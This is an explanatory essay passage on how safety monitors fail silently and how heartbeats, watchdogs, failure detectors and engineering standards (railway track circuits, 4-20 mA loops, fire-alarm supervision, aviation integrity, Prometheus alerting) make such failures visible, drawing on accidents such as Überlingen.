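On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany while a monitor at Zurich's air traffic control center was out of action because of planned work. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, recorded 71 deaths.

The Zurich center was controlling the planes and had begun work on its radar data system at 21:00 UTC. According to Aviation Safety Network, the radar ran in a "fallback mode" that no longer displayed the visual conflict alert, which marks aircraft that are getting too close. The center raised the minimum distance between aircraft from five to seven nautical miles. At about 21:15 one of the two controllers went to rest, leaving the other to cover two workstations on different radio frequencies. Nobody had told the remaining controller that the visual alert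 was off, so he had no reason to doubt that the absence of an alert meant the aircraft were safely apart.

Two other warnings failed to reach the Zurich controller. A separate audible alert went off about half a minute before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the conflict on their own system and tried to call, but the work in Zurich had also taken the main telephone lines out of service. FirstEnergy's operators, by contrast, received their neighbors' calls but discounted them.

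The missing alert was one of several causes, which also included unclear procedures for the collision-avoidance equipment aboard the planes. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU criticized Skyguide, the company that ran the center, and not the controller. That seems right about the alert. A planned outage is the easiest kind of monitor failure to announce, because the people doing the work know in advance what will stop and when. They could have put a notice on the controller's screen, where the alert would have appeared, and left it there until the alert was working again.

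### Cockpit weather radar, 2012

A monitor can also display the wrong age for its data. Many pilots of small aircraft receive weather-radar images in the cockpit, each labelled with its age. In a 2012 alert, the US safety board warned that the label gave the time since the service provider had assembled the image, not the age of the radar data in it. The data was always older than the label indicated, because the provider needed time to collect, process and combine readings from many radar stations on the ground. In extreme cases, which the board did not consider typical, the difference could be 15 to 20 minutes for the oldest data.

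A simple check for staleness would miss this error, because the image itself was new. The error matters most when a pilot uses the image to find a way between storms, which can move or grow a lot in 15 minutes. An accurate label would require each radar station to timestamp its readings as it takes them, and every later stage to preserve those timestamps. For an image built from many sources, the safest age to show is that of the oldest part.

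### How the warnings were lost

In most of these cases, somebody or something in the system had the information the operator needed. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver signaled the loss of satellites, but too weakly and in the wrong room, and the autopilot did not pass the same information on to the console. The staff working on Zurich's radar knew they had changed its mode. The finished radar image showed its own time instead of the radar stations' original times. FirstEnergy's servers paged the IT staff but not the control room. Better detection would have added little, because the information was already in the system but did not reach the person relying on the monitor.

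Fixing how an alarm reaches the operator is often cheap. The *Royal Majesty* needed a siren connected to a switch that already existed. Finding the gap beforehand is harder, because each part can meet its own specification while the chain as a whole fails. The NTSB recommended failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers consider what would follow if each part of a design failed. A practical trial in harbor could have done much the same, with somebody unplugging the antenna and checking whether the officer at the console noticed.

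Another weakness was that some safeguards shared a source with the monitor they were supposed to check, so a single failure could defeat both. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm compared two estimates based on the same compass and speed sensor, and Buncefield's three alarms all used one gauge. These safeguards looked independent because they worked against many other faults. The problem on flight 255 was instead incomplete coverage, because the fail light responded to faults inside the unit but not to the loss of its power supply.

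Frequent minor failures also taught people the wrong response, because the GPS chopping had always passed and the tank gauge had always come free. The staff were right to treat most of these episodes as minor, but they had no signal to distinguish the serious one. An announcement that grew more insistent as a failure continued would have provided that signal, since the GPS dropout lasted several hours, much longer than the ones the crew knew.

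### The limits of accident reports as evidence

These investigations show little about how often monitors fail harmlessly. We know about the Buncefield gauge's 14 earlier failures only because investigators looked for them after the next one led to an explosion. After the Detroit crash, Northwest replaced the same circuit breaker throughout its MD-80 fleet and found three defective ones among those it removed, the Detroit Free Press reported. This suggests that some breakers had faults that had not caused a crash, but it doesn't show how often take-off warnings lost power in service.

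The investigations cannot establish whether operators would have heeded a better announcement either. The NTSB's statement that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers would have been alerted is a judgment about something that never happened. There is some reason to doubt it, because the second officer ignored several accurate reports from his lookouts. But those reports conflicted with a display he trusted, and an alarm about the GPS would have warned him that the display itself might be wrong. At Buncefield, however, supervisors who noticed a stuck gauge had repeatedly freed it or called for help, so a clear message at 03:05 would probably have prompted one of them to do so again. They would have had more than two hours to act.

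Some of the evidence about what people noticed is also weak. The *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. By then the gap should have been many miles, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not making deliberate cross-checks. Witnesses may misremember, or protect themselves when their careers are at stake. The instruments' records are more reliable, but they show only what a screen displayed, not whether anyone noticed it.

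Hindsight is also a problem, because a report presents each clue with its explanation, so readers already know what the flat gauge or the strange red lights mean. The operators saw these clues one at a time, among many signals that meant nothing. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, tried to correct for this by reconstructing the events leading to the collision from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. The reconstruction helps show what each person could have known at a given moment, but not what the controller would have done if someone had told him his conflict alert was off.

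## What silence proves, and how heartbeats and time-outs work

An hour of silence from a monitor is some evidence that it has failed, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often the monitor normally raises alarms. The silence is suspicious if the monitor usually raises several alarms an hour, but means almost nothing if it raises one a month. In that case, the operator needs some other sign that the monitor is still running. Computer scientists have worked out what the absence of such a sign can prove and how long to wait before acting on it.

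### How suspicious silence should be

Suppose that, before taking the silence into account, the operator puts the probability that the monitor is dead at p. A dead monitor is certain to stay silent. A working one raises alarms at an average rate of r per hour. If the alarms occur independently of one another, the probability that a working monitor raises none for t hours is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718 and rt is the number of alarms the operator would have expected in that time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the silent monitor is dead:

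p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−rt))

If a monitor normally raises six alarms an hour and starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dead, the probability that it is dead is only about 2% after 30 minutes of silence. It reaches 50% after 69 minutes and 89% after 90 minutes. The probability rises slowly and then steeply because each expected alarm that fails to arrive multiplies the odds of failure by e. FirstEnergy's operators had much stronger evidence, since they would normally have seen scores of alarms in the 90 minutes before they suspected a problem.

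For a monitor that raises one alarm a month, the probability of failure stays near its initial 0.1% after 90 minutes of silence. On the evidence of silence alone, it would take almost seven months to reach 50%, and the monitor could also fail during that time. Monitors of rare events, such as fires or collisions, therefore need a separate signal that shows they are working even when nothing has gone wrong.

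Even for a busy monitor, the result depends heavily on the assumed alarm rate. If the monitor raises only three alarms an hour at night, the figure after 90 minutes drops from 89% to 8%. Real alarms also cluster, because one storm can set off dozens and a calm day none, so the formula overstates the evidence from a quiet spell. A watchdog that counts alarms needs a baseline for the hour and the season.

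### Heartbeats, watchdogs and time-outs

A heartbeat makes silence informative because the monitor sends it even when all is well. Suppose the network loses one heartbeat in a hundred, at random, and the probability that the monitor is dead starts at 0.001 as before. One missing heartbeat raises that probability to 9%, two in a row to 91%, and three to 99.9%. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, half a minute of silence is stronger evidence of a dead monitor than an hour and a half without alarms from the busy monitor.

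Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, describe the simple scheme that many systems use. With illustrative times added, it works like this:

1. The monitor sends the watchdog a heartbeat every ten seconds.
2. When a heartbeat arrives, the watchdog marks the monitor as trusted and starts a 25-second timer. This fixed waiting period is the *time-out*.
3. If a newer heartbeat arrives in time, the watchdog restarts the timer.
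4. If the timer runs out, the watchdog marks the monitor as suspect, and can alert the operator.
5. If a heartbeat arrives after that, the watchdog marks the monitor as trusted again.

A short time-out catches crashes quickly but raises more false alerts, and a long one does the reverse. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) describes the interval between heartbeats as a compromise between performance and delay. More frequent heartbeats use more computing time but allow a failure to be detected sooner.

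Many small devices have a hardware watchdog. Lou, Huang and Smith (2019), in *Comprehensive and Efficient Runtime Checking in System Software through Watchdogs*, explain that its counter runs down towards zero, and that the software must keep resetting the counter to show that it is still running. If the counter reaches zero, the watchdog restarts the processor. Some watchdogs act in stages, for example by recording debugging information or switching the device to a safe state before the restart.

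Automatic restarts can hide a failure from the operator. If a monitor freezes at 2:00 and its watchdog restarts it at 2:10, the monitor looks healthy again, but nothing was watching the process for those ten minutes. The watchdog should therefore announce the restart and the times of the gap, so the operator can check for anything the monitor missed.

### Why a slow sender can look dead

The classic theory of such schemes comes from *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996), which defines two properties for judging them. A failure detector, the paper's term for a mechanism that does a watchdog's job, has *completeness* if it eventually suspects every process that has crashed. *Accuracy* limits how often it wrongly suspects processes that are still running. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting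 every process or perfectly accurate by suspecting none.

If messages can take any length of time to arrive, no detector can guarantee that it will catch every crash and never declare a running monitor dead. Suppose a watchdog has waited a minute without receiving a heartbeat. The monitor may have crashed, or it may be running and its heartbeats will arrive in the second minute. The watchdog has received nothing in either case, so it cannot tell which is true. Waiting two minutes doesn't help, because the heartbeats could take three. Any fixed time-out will therefore sometimes be wrong, but a watchdog that never declares the monitor dead will miss every crash.

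Silence proves a failure only when there is a guaranteed limit on how long a heartbeat can take to arrive. If a monitor sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a dedicated cable always delivers it within 2 seconds, then more than 12 seconds of silence proves that the monitor or the cable has failed. Few shared networks can guarantee such a limit.

Very long delays happen in practice. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, recorded heartbeats between computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. One computer sent a heartbeat every 10 milliseconds, and half of them arrived within about 10 milliseconds of the one before. Yet once, nothing arrived from it for 219.7 seconds, although it had not crashed. A watchdog with a three-minute time-out, 18,000 times the normal interval, would have wrongly reported a crash.

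Chandra and Toueg's practical solution is to lengthen the watchdog's time-out for a sender each time a late heartbeat shows that a suspicion was wrong. In many real systems, the false suspicions eventually stop for long enough for the watchdog to be useful. But unless the watchdog can also shorten its time-out again, one night of network delays would slow the detection of every later crash.

Since some false suspicions are unavoidable, they should do as little harm as possible. Chandra and Toueg require that a wrongly suspected process can keep doing its job. They contrast this with Isis, an earlier system that forced any suspected process to crash and so made every suspicion true. Forcing a lone monitor to crash would be a bad policy, because it would turn a network delay into a real loss of monitoring. A suspected monitor should keep raising alarms, and the operator should keep responding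 to them.

A watchdog can't distinguish a crashed monitor from a slow one, so "No heartbeat since 02:10" is a safer fault announcement than "the monitor has crashed," which may be false. It also gives the operator the time from which to check for missed events.

### Measuring speed and accuracy

A guarantee that a watchdog will *eventually* notice a crash is of little use to a nurse. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed three measures that can be written into a specification:

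- *Detection time* runs from the crash until the watchdog begins to suspect the monitor for good.
- *Mistake recurrence time* runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- *Mistake duration* is how long the watchdog takes to correct a false suspicion.

A watchdog's accuracy needs two measures, the share of time it is right and how often it raises false alerts. Suppose one watchdog alternates between 12 minutes of correct trust and four minutes of false suspicion, while another alternates between three minutes of trust and one of suspicion. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second raises four times as many false alerts, which matters a great deal to operators who have to respond to each one.

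Chen and colleagues also found two flaws in the simple scheme, both caused by starting the timer when a heartbeat arrives. If one heartbeat arrives unusually fast, the timer starts early and the next heartbeat is more likely to miss the deadline. If the last heartbeat before a crash is very slow, the watchdog detects the crash only after that delay plus the full time-out.

Their solution was to set each heartbeat's deadline a fixed time after the monitor sends it. Once the deadline passes, the watchdog trusts the monitor only if that heartbeat or a later one has arrived. Detection therefore never takes longer than this fixed time plus the interval between heartbeats, even if the network delays or loses messages. The basic version requires the two computers to have synchronized clocks.

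In their worked example, the watchdog must detect a crash within 30 seconds and, on average, make at most one mistake a month and correct it within a minute. The network loses 1% of messages and delivers the rest in an average of 0.02 seconds. The calculation gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds, with a deadline 20.03 seconds after each one is sent. The watchdog then falsely suspects a crash only if three heartbeats in a row are lost or late.

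This result assumes that the network loses each message independently, but losses on real networks are often correlated. In *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan about ten times a second for a week. Only 0.4% were lost, but the losses tended to come in bursts, the longest of which was 1,093 heartbeats, or about two minutes. A watchdog that tolerated two missing heartbeats would have raised a false alert.

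In the theory, that alert counts as a mistake, because the sender was still running. But if the monitor's alarms take the same route as its heartbeats, no alarm could have reached the operator during those two minutes, so the alert was correct. Heartbeats should take the same route as the alarms wherever possible, because on a more reliable route they can keep arriving after the alarms no longer can.

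The choice of algorithm probably matters less for human operators than for software. Wang and colleagues compared 13 detectors, including some derived from Chen's, and found that none was best under all conditions. Sending heartbeats ten times as often clearly improved accuracy only when failures had to be detected within about a tenth of a second. With two seconds allowed, even the best settings produced between 17 and 42 false suspicions a day. Longer waits reduced this to about one a day. Few operators could respond within two seconds, so a longer time-out does them little harm and prevents many false alerts. These figures come from a research network with very frequent heartbeats, so a hospital or power company would have to measure its own.

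### Graded suspicion

A time-out turns gradually accumulating evidence into a sudden verdict. The *phi accrual failure detector*, which Hayashibara and colleagues developed, instead outputs a number, φ (phi), that grows as the silence continues. It records the intervals between recent heartbeats, calculates their mean and standard deviation, and assumes that future intervals will follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. From this it works out the probability that a live sender's next heartbeat would take even longer than the present wait. Phi is that probability on a reversed logarithmic scale:

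φ = −log₁₀(probability that the next heartbeat is still to come)

A φ of 1 means that one in ten heartbeats from a live sender would be this late, a φ of 2 one in a hundred, and a φ of 3 one in a thousand. Suppose heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second. Then φ reaches 1 about 11.3 seconds after the last heartbeat, 2 at 12.3 seconds and 3 at 13.1 seconds. If the network becomes less regular and the standard deviation grows to 3 seconds, the detector adjusts automatically, and φ does not reach 3 until about 19.3 seconds.

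Phi (φ) indicates how unlikely a live sender is to be this late, but it is easy to misread as the probability that the sender is dead. When φ is 3, the chance of wrongly identifying a failure is about 0.1%, according to *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, a manual page for the commercial data platform Hazelcast. The probability that the sender is dead also depends on how often senders die. If that probability was one in a thousand beforehand, Bayes' rule raises it to only about 50% when φ reaches 3. A monitor that sends a heartbeat every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day, so a threshold of 3 would cause eight or nine false suspicions a day.

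Hazelcast sets its default threshold at 10. In the example above, φ would reach 10 after about 16.4 seconds. Under the bell curve model, only one heartbeat in ten billion from a live sender would be that late, but the model covers small variations in delay, not lost messages. If a single heartbeat goes missing, the next one arrives about 20 seconds after the last one received, and by then φ has passed 20. In the Japan–Switzerland test, single lost heartbeats kept causing false suspicions until the threshold was somewhere between 8 and 12. At high values, φ is better treated as a setting to adjust by trial than as a probability.

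Hayashibara and colleagues found that the φ detector was about as fast and accurate as Chen's on the same data. Its advantage is that different users can act at different values of φ. In their example, a computer that hands out jobs stops sending new ones to a suspect machine at a low value, moves that machine's unfinished jobs elsewhere at a moderate value, and removes the machine from its list at a high one. A hospital could similarly notify a technician at a low value and the nurses at a higher one. The designer would have to translate the number into an instruction for the nurses, because φ would mean little to them.

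### What a heartbeat shows

A heartbeat that arrives on time shows that the code sending it has run and that the path to the watchdog is open. *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems* says only that the component works "correctly enough to send messages". The component may still be computing wrong answers.

*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examines 100 failures in five widely used server programs. In each case, part of a program had failed while the rest kept running. In 48 of them, some function was stuck, but the program's heartbeat could still respond on time. Another 15 were silent failures such as lost data or wrong results. Developers took a median of more than six days to diagnose a failure, partly because the symptoms were misleading.

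A designer can make a heartbeat more informative by tying it to the monitor's real work, or can test the whole path from event to alarm:

| Sign of life | What it shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare heartbeat from a separate part of the program | The program exists and can send messages | The alarm code is stuck, the data are stale or the answers are wrong |
| Heartbeat that the program sends only after finishing a round of work | The main steps ran to the end | The answers are wrong, or alarms do not reach the operator |
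| End-to-end test, in which a planted event must produce an alarm at the operator's end | The whole chain worked for that event | Other kinds of event fail, or the chain has broken since the test |

Programmers can tie a heartbeat to real work by having the program set a flag at each important step and send the heartbeat only if every flag is set at the end of the round. Lou and colleagues recommend this for hardware watchdogs, along with checks on memory and other resources. On the invented hospital ward, the sepsis monitor would send its heartbeat only after it had read fresh data for every bed, calculated every score and passed on any alerts. A frozen alarm program like FirstEnergy's would stop sending such heartbeats because it would never finish the round.

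A system can finish its work and still produce a nonsensical result, particularly if it uses AI. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that run large language models, describes silent failures in which the service returns "200 OK", the standard web code for success, and passes every normal health check while failing at its task. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a case in a personal AI assistant. A logging bug put a web error page where the language model's input should have contained news, and the model wrote a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, which the assistant delivered as a routine digest. A heartbeat sent after each finished report would have arrived as usual.

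An end-to-end test covers more of the chain, but only for the event it uses. For the 2020 paper, Lou and colleagues reproduced 22 partial failures in six systems and ran several kinds of check on them every second. The systems' built-in heartbeats detected none. Planted requests detected only three, because most of the failures affected functions that those requests did not use. Watching logs and performance figures detected 11, but in one system between 3% and 10% of these checks raised false alarms. Checks that imitate the program's own risky operations, such as writing a file to the same disk, did best. They detected 20, with a median delay of 4.2 seconds, but reduced the systems' throughput by 5% to 7%.

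Planted requests scored poorly, but planted events might do better in an alarm system. A database has hundreds of internal functions, and a few requests exercise only a small part of them. An alarm system's main function is to turn an event into an alarm the operator notices, and a planted event can exercise most of the steps involved. Planted events should rotate through different kinds and enter at the sensor rather than at a later step. The gap might also be smaller in an independent test, because Lou and colleagues designed the winning method themselves and took seven of the 22 cases from their own earlier study.

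Operators will learn to ignore alarms if a test alarm sounds in the control room every few minutes. A program can intercept the test alarm just before it reaches the display, but then the test does not cover the display or the loudspeaker. One compromise is to intercept most test alarms and let one through at the start of each shift, when the operator expects it and can report if it does not come.

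Heartbeats can also show an operator which part of a system has failed. *The MACHO Data Pipeline* describes software from the 1990s for an astronomical survey, in which one hung process could halt all the others. Operators could rarely tell which process had hung, so they generally had to restart everything. The developers gave every process its own visible heartbeat so that operators could find the hung process and deal with only that one.

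### Who watches the watchdog

A watchdog is also a monitor, so its silence is equally ambiguous. Wu's study of the AI assistant describes several silent failures. An unexpected character in some text stopped a monitoring script, and nobody noticed for seven days. A quirk of the operating system's command language disabled an alarm meant to report a watchdog's own failure. A set of 67 automated checks ran for months without checking anything because their commands were empty. Someone looking only for failed checks would have seen nothing wrong in any of these cases.

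People found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at what the assistant sent them, not through tests or health checks. Wu studied a single system, which he ran himself, and could include only failures that somebody eventually noticed. The percentage may therefore not apply elsewhere, but the cases show that watchdogs fail in ordinary ways.

Adding a watchdog to check a monitor helps only if the two can fail separately. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of the monitor's downtime comes from a cause that also stops the watchdog, such as a power cut or a faulty software update, both are down about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as much. A second watchdog on the same power supply would hardly reduce that figure.

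Lou and colleagues recommend placing one watchdog inside the monitor's program and another outside it. The inner one can read the program's internal state and detect that a single function is stuck. The outer one has less information but keeps working if the whole program, including the inner watchdog, becomes unresponsive. Two monitors on separate computers can also watch each other, which avoids an endless chain of monitors, but one failure could still stop both.

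The chain has to end with a person or with something simple enough to test easily, such as a light that stays on only while heartbeats arrive. Wu began testing each check by deliberately introducing the faults it was meant to catch, to confirm that it raised an alert. Operators could test a watchdog the same way, by stopping the monitor at an agreed time and seeing whether the announcement reaches the right person.

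### How much of the time a monitor is blind

Heartbeats and periodic tests both aim to reduce the time a monitor spends dead. A simple formula estimates the share of time it is blind:

failure rate × [(1 − C)T/2 + CR]

Here C is the share of faults that the monitor or its watchdog detects at once, T is the interval between full tests, and R is the time a repair takes. A fault that escapes immediate detection can begin at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval, T/2. A fault detected at once lasts only until someone repairs it.

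Suppose a monitor fails once in five years, so the failure rate is 0.2 a year, and repairs take eight hours. The table gives the time blind with and without self-detection:

| Interval between full tests | No self-detection (C = 0) | 90% self-detection (C = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10%, or about 37 days a year | 1.0%, or about 4 days |
| One month | 0.8%, or about 3 days | 0.1%, or about 9 hours |
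| One week | 0.2%, or about 17 hours | 0.04%, or about 3 hours |

Monthly tests without self-detection do slightly better than yearly tests with 90% self-detection. But tests take staff time and can introduce faults, as happened with the unlocked lever at Buncefield, so a good watchdog may still be the better choice. The formula is an approximation that slightly overstates the longest blind periods (the exact figure for yearly tests without self-detection is 9.4%) and leaves out the repair time for faults that a test finds. It also assumes that a full test finds every fault, but any fault the test misses will last until the monitor fails to report a real event.

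In the formula, undetected downtime is also more dangerous than detected downtime, because people can watch the process by hand if they know the monitor has failed, but otherwise they keep relying on it. With yearly tests and 90% self-detection, the monitor is out of action for about four days a year on average, and the operator knows about less than two hours of that. Quicker repairs would barely change the total, while raising C from 0.9 to 0.95 would almost halve it.

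C is hard to estimate before a system has been in use for years. The results from the 22 partial failures can't be used to estimate it, because they leave out complete crashes, which heartbeats detect well. For the operator's purposes, C should also count only the faults that the operator is told about. Faults like FirstEnergy's, which automatic pages reported only to its IT staff, would not count.

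## How engineering standards make equipment report its own faults

Long before FirstEnergy's alarms stopped, engineers in other industries had found ways for a device to show that it had failed, and committees had written many of these methods into standards. Most of the rules arose from a particular failure or nuisance, but few came with measurements of how much they help.

### Circuits in which a fault changes the signal

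Railways have used one such design since the 1870s. The American engineer William Robinson first built a track circuit in which an arriving train switched on a current, which turned the signal to danger. If the battery died or a wire broke, the signal stayed clear even with a train on the line. Robinson then reversed the arrangement and patented the *closed track circuit* in 1872. It works like this:

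1. Insulated joints separate one section of track electrically from the next.
2. A battery at one end sends a small current along one rail, through a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the other end, and back along the other rail.
3. While the current flows, the relay stays closed and the signal can show clear.
4. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. The current takes this shortcut, the relay opens, and the signal shows danger.

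A dead battery or a broken wire also cuts off the current, so the signal shows danger and the section counts as occupied. Nothing has to keep working after the fault to report it. The driver can't tell a broken wire from a train ahead, but doesn't need to, because stopping is right in both cases. Few monitors have such a simple safe response. If a crashed sepsis monitor marked every patient on the ward as septic, the nurses would rightly check them all, but they might also start unnecessary treatment.

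A track circuit's design protects only against faults that remove the current. Rust or crushed leaves can insulate a train's wheels from the rails, so the section looks empty. In 2009 a Washington Metro train hit a stopped one, and nine people died. The NTSB found that the control system did not detect the stopped train because a stray signal in the electronic track circuit resembled the normal one. It is hard to say how many collisions track circuits have prevented, because railways introduced better brakes and other signalling improvements in the same decades.

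Factories need similar protection for measurements, which can take many values. If zero current meant an empty tank, a cut cable would look the same as an empty tank. The usual instrument loop therefore uses 4 milliamps (mA) for the bottom of the range and 20 mA for the top. A half-full tank gives 12 mA, and a cut cable gives zero, which no level in the tank can produce. Engineers call the 4 mA level a *live zero*. The idea came from older instruments that sent readings as air pressure, from 3 to 15 pounds per square inch.

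Later transmitters could detect some of their own faults, but manufacturers chose different currents to report them. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation equipment in the process industries, set common levels in its recommendation NE 43. Valid readings run from 3.8 to 20.5 mA, slightly beyond the nominal range. A current of 3.6 mA or less, or 21 mA or more, means a fault. The makers of the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver and autopilot had no such shared understanding of how the receiver would mark a bad position.

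The convention works only if the receiving system applies it. A control system that treats 3.6 mA as an ordinary reading will calculate a level of −2.5% and may open the inlet valve to fill a tank that is already full. Installers can often choose whether a transmitter reports its faults with a low or a high current, and for a tank that might overflow, the high current is safer if a downstream system misreads it. They can't choose the signal from a cut cable, which is always zero. The convention would not detect a stuck gauge like Buncefield's, because the gauge would keep sending a steady current within the normal range.

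### Separate signals for faults

A fire alarm needs separate signals for a fire and a broken wire, because evacuating people for every broken wire would teach them to ignore the alarm. In a *supervised circuit*, the alarm panel sends a small current through the detector wiring to a resistor at the far end. With 24 volts and a 4,700-ohm resistor, for example, about 5 mA flows. If the wire breaks, the current falls to zero and the panel gives a "trouble" signal. When a detector senses smoke, it lets much more current through, and the panel sounds the alarm.

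NFPA's alarm code requires the system to indicate a break in the wiring within 200 seconds. A person may silence the audible warning, but it must return at least every 24 hours until somebody fixes the fault. If a building loses mains power, the code normally has the system wait one to three hours before reporting the loss to a remote monitoring station, since a local power cut could otherwise produce hundreds of reports at once. Batteries keep the alarm working in the meantime.

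NFPA's separate Life Safety Code requires a building to be evacuated or placed under a fire watch, in which people patrol and look for fire themselves, if a mandatory fire alarm system is out of service for more than four hours in a day. Supervision checks the wiring but not whether the detectors can sense smoke, so the alarm code also requires periodic sensitivity tests.

Hospital equipment has a similar second channel in the technical alarm conditions of the IEC alarm standard. The standard ranks technical and physiological alarms on the same scale, according to how serious the harm could be and how soon it could occur:

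| Possible harm if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High priority | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no signal |

"Immediate" means harm could develop too fast for a person to correct the problem by hand, while "prompt" means there is enough time to do so. On this scale, a crash of the ward's sepsis monitor would probably have medium priority, because a missed case could be fatal but usually only after hours. If an alarm system spans several devices, such as a bedside monitor and a central station, a lost connection between them must also create a technical alarm condition. The nurses' panel in the invented example would then show that it had lost contact with the program instead of showing an empty list.

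Researchers have tested one part of this standard, the sounds. The 2006 edition offered a short melody for each type of problem, including equipment failure, but in experiments, listeners learned the melodies slowly and confused them. A 2020 amendment added sounds that resemble what they stand for. These experiments tested whether people could recognize an alarm, so they don't show that patients fared better.

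Modern industrial sensors can diagnose dozens of faults in themselves, far more than a control-room operator can interpret. NAMUR's recommendation NE 107 sorts them into four categories:

| Status | Meaning | Can the operator use the reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The device or its connections have a fault | No |
| Function check | Someone is working on the device | Not for now |
| Out of specification | The device is operating outside its permitted conditions, or its own checks suggest the reading may be off | With caution |
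| Maintenance required | The device still works, but wear will soon affect it | Yes |

The operator sees only the category, while maintenance staff get the detailed diagnosis. "Function check" would have suited Zurich's conflict alert during the planned work in 2002. "Out of specification" is close in meaning to degraded competence. An AI monitor could use it for the heart patients on the hypothetical ward, but it would first have to detect that these patients were different.

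### Satellite navigation and the cost of a missed warning

Aviation has the most exact requirement for announcing a fault. In satellite navigation, *integrity* is the trust a pilot can place in the reported position, including the system's ability to warn in time when that position is unsafe to use. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation standards agency, defines it with three quantities. The *alert limit* is the largest position error acceptable without a warning. The *time-to-alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error passing that limit and the warning. The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error passes the limit and no warning arrives in time.

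The limits depend on the phase of flight. ICAO sets these for APV-I, a type of approach in which satellites guide an aircraft down towards the runway until the pilots must be able to see it:

| Requirement | Figure for APV-I |
|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 meters |
| Vertical alert limit | 50 meters |
| Time-to-alert | 10 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Continuity risk | 8 in a million in any 15 seconds |

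An aircraft approaching at 70 meters a second travels 700 meters in the ten seconds allowed for a warning. The receiver calculates a *protection level*, an upper bound on its position error that should hold with the required probability, given the satellites' positions and signal quality. It relies on this bound because it would need to know its true position to measure the error itself. If the bound exceeds the alert limit, the receiver withdraws the guidance, even if the actual error is small.

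The bound depends on checks made outside the aircraft. In the US system, ground stations at precisely surveyed points receive the same satellite signals as the aircraft. Each station runs a continuous known-answer test by comparing the position calculated from the signals with its surveyed position. When a satellite's signal goes wrong, the system broadcasts a warning not to use it.

The continuity requirement limits unexpected losses of guidance, including those caused by false warnings. The allowed risk is 8 in a million per 15 seconds, which adds up to about 80 in a million, or one approach in 12,500, over an approach of 150 seconds. This is about 400 times the risk allowed for an unannounced dangerous error. An unnecessary warning does little harm because pilots can usually climb away and try again.

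These figures came from experience with the radio-based instrument landing system, whose ground monitors shut down a faulty transmitter, and from targets for landing accidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regularly publishes comparisons of satellite positions with surveyed ones, which measure the standard's technical effect. But such a small risk is hard to confirm by counting events alone. Even with no dangerous errors, it would take about 15 million independent approaches to establish with 95% confidence that the risk was below 2 in 10 million. The case for the figure therefore depends partly on models of how errors arise.

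### How software marks stale data

Industrial data protocols attach a quality code to each value. OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging factory data, labels values good, uncertain or bad, and more detailed codes give the reason. One uncertain code means that whatever supplied the value has stopped updating it. The value can also carry the time its source produced it, which the cockpit weather images did not show. The IEC 60870-5 protocols, which many power companies use to collect readings from substations, can mark a value "not topical" if its last update failed or is overdue. A quality code helps only if the receiving program reads it and changes what the operator sees, which the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot did not do.

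Prometheus, a widely used open-source program for monitoring computer systems, leaves stale values out of query results instead of labelling them. It collects measurements from each machine at regular intervals. If a machine stops responding or stops supplying a particular measurement, Prometheus marks the affected measurements as stale, and later queries return nothing for them. Without that mark, a query would by default keep using the last value for up to five minutes.

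This prevents an old number from passing as a new one, but it can falsely reassure operators in another way. Suppose an alert fires when a disk is more than 90% full. If the machine crashes, the measurement disappears. With no value above 90%, the alert stops firing and may even appear as resolved. Engineers have to add separate alerts for machines that don't respond and measurements that are missing.

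Prometheus can also fail. A common precaution is an alert whose condition is always true, so it fires constantly. Prometheus keeps sending it to an outside service, which pages an engineer if it stops arriving. Many installations name this alert "Watchdog", although it works as a heartbeat and the outside service is the watchdog. Because the alert passes through the same steps as real alerts, it also stops if the alert program stalls, as FirstEnergy's did. But it does not test whether the rules for real problems are correct or whether the outside service is working.

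These software practices come from engineers' experience running large systems. They are easy to test by stopping a program on purpose, but such tests do not show how often the practices shorten an outage.

### The rule that followed the blackout

North American grid companies must now have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies their system operators when the alarm processor has failed, which FirstEnergy lacked. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010-1) imposes this obligation in Requirement R4 on transmission operators, which run the lines, and balancing authorities, which match generation to demand. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (IRO-018-1) imposes the same obligation on reliability coordinators such as MISO.

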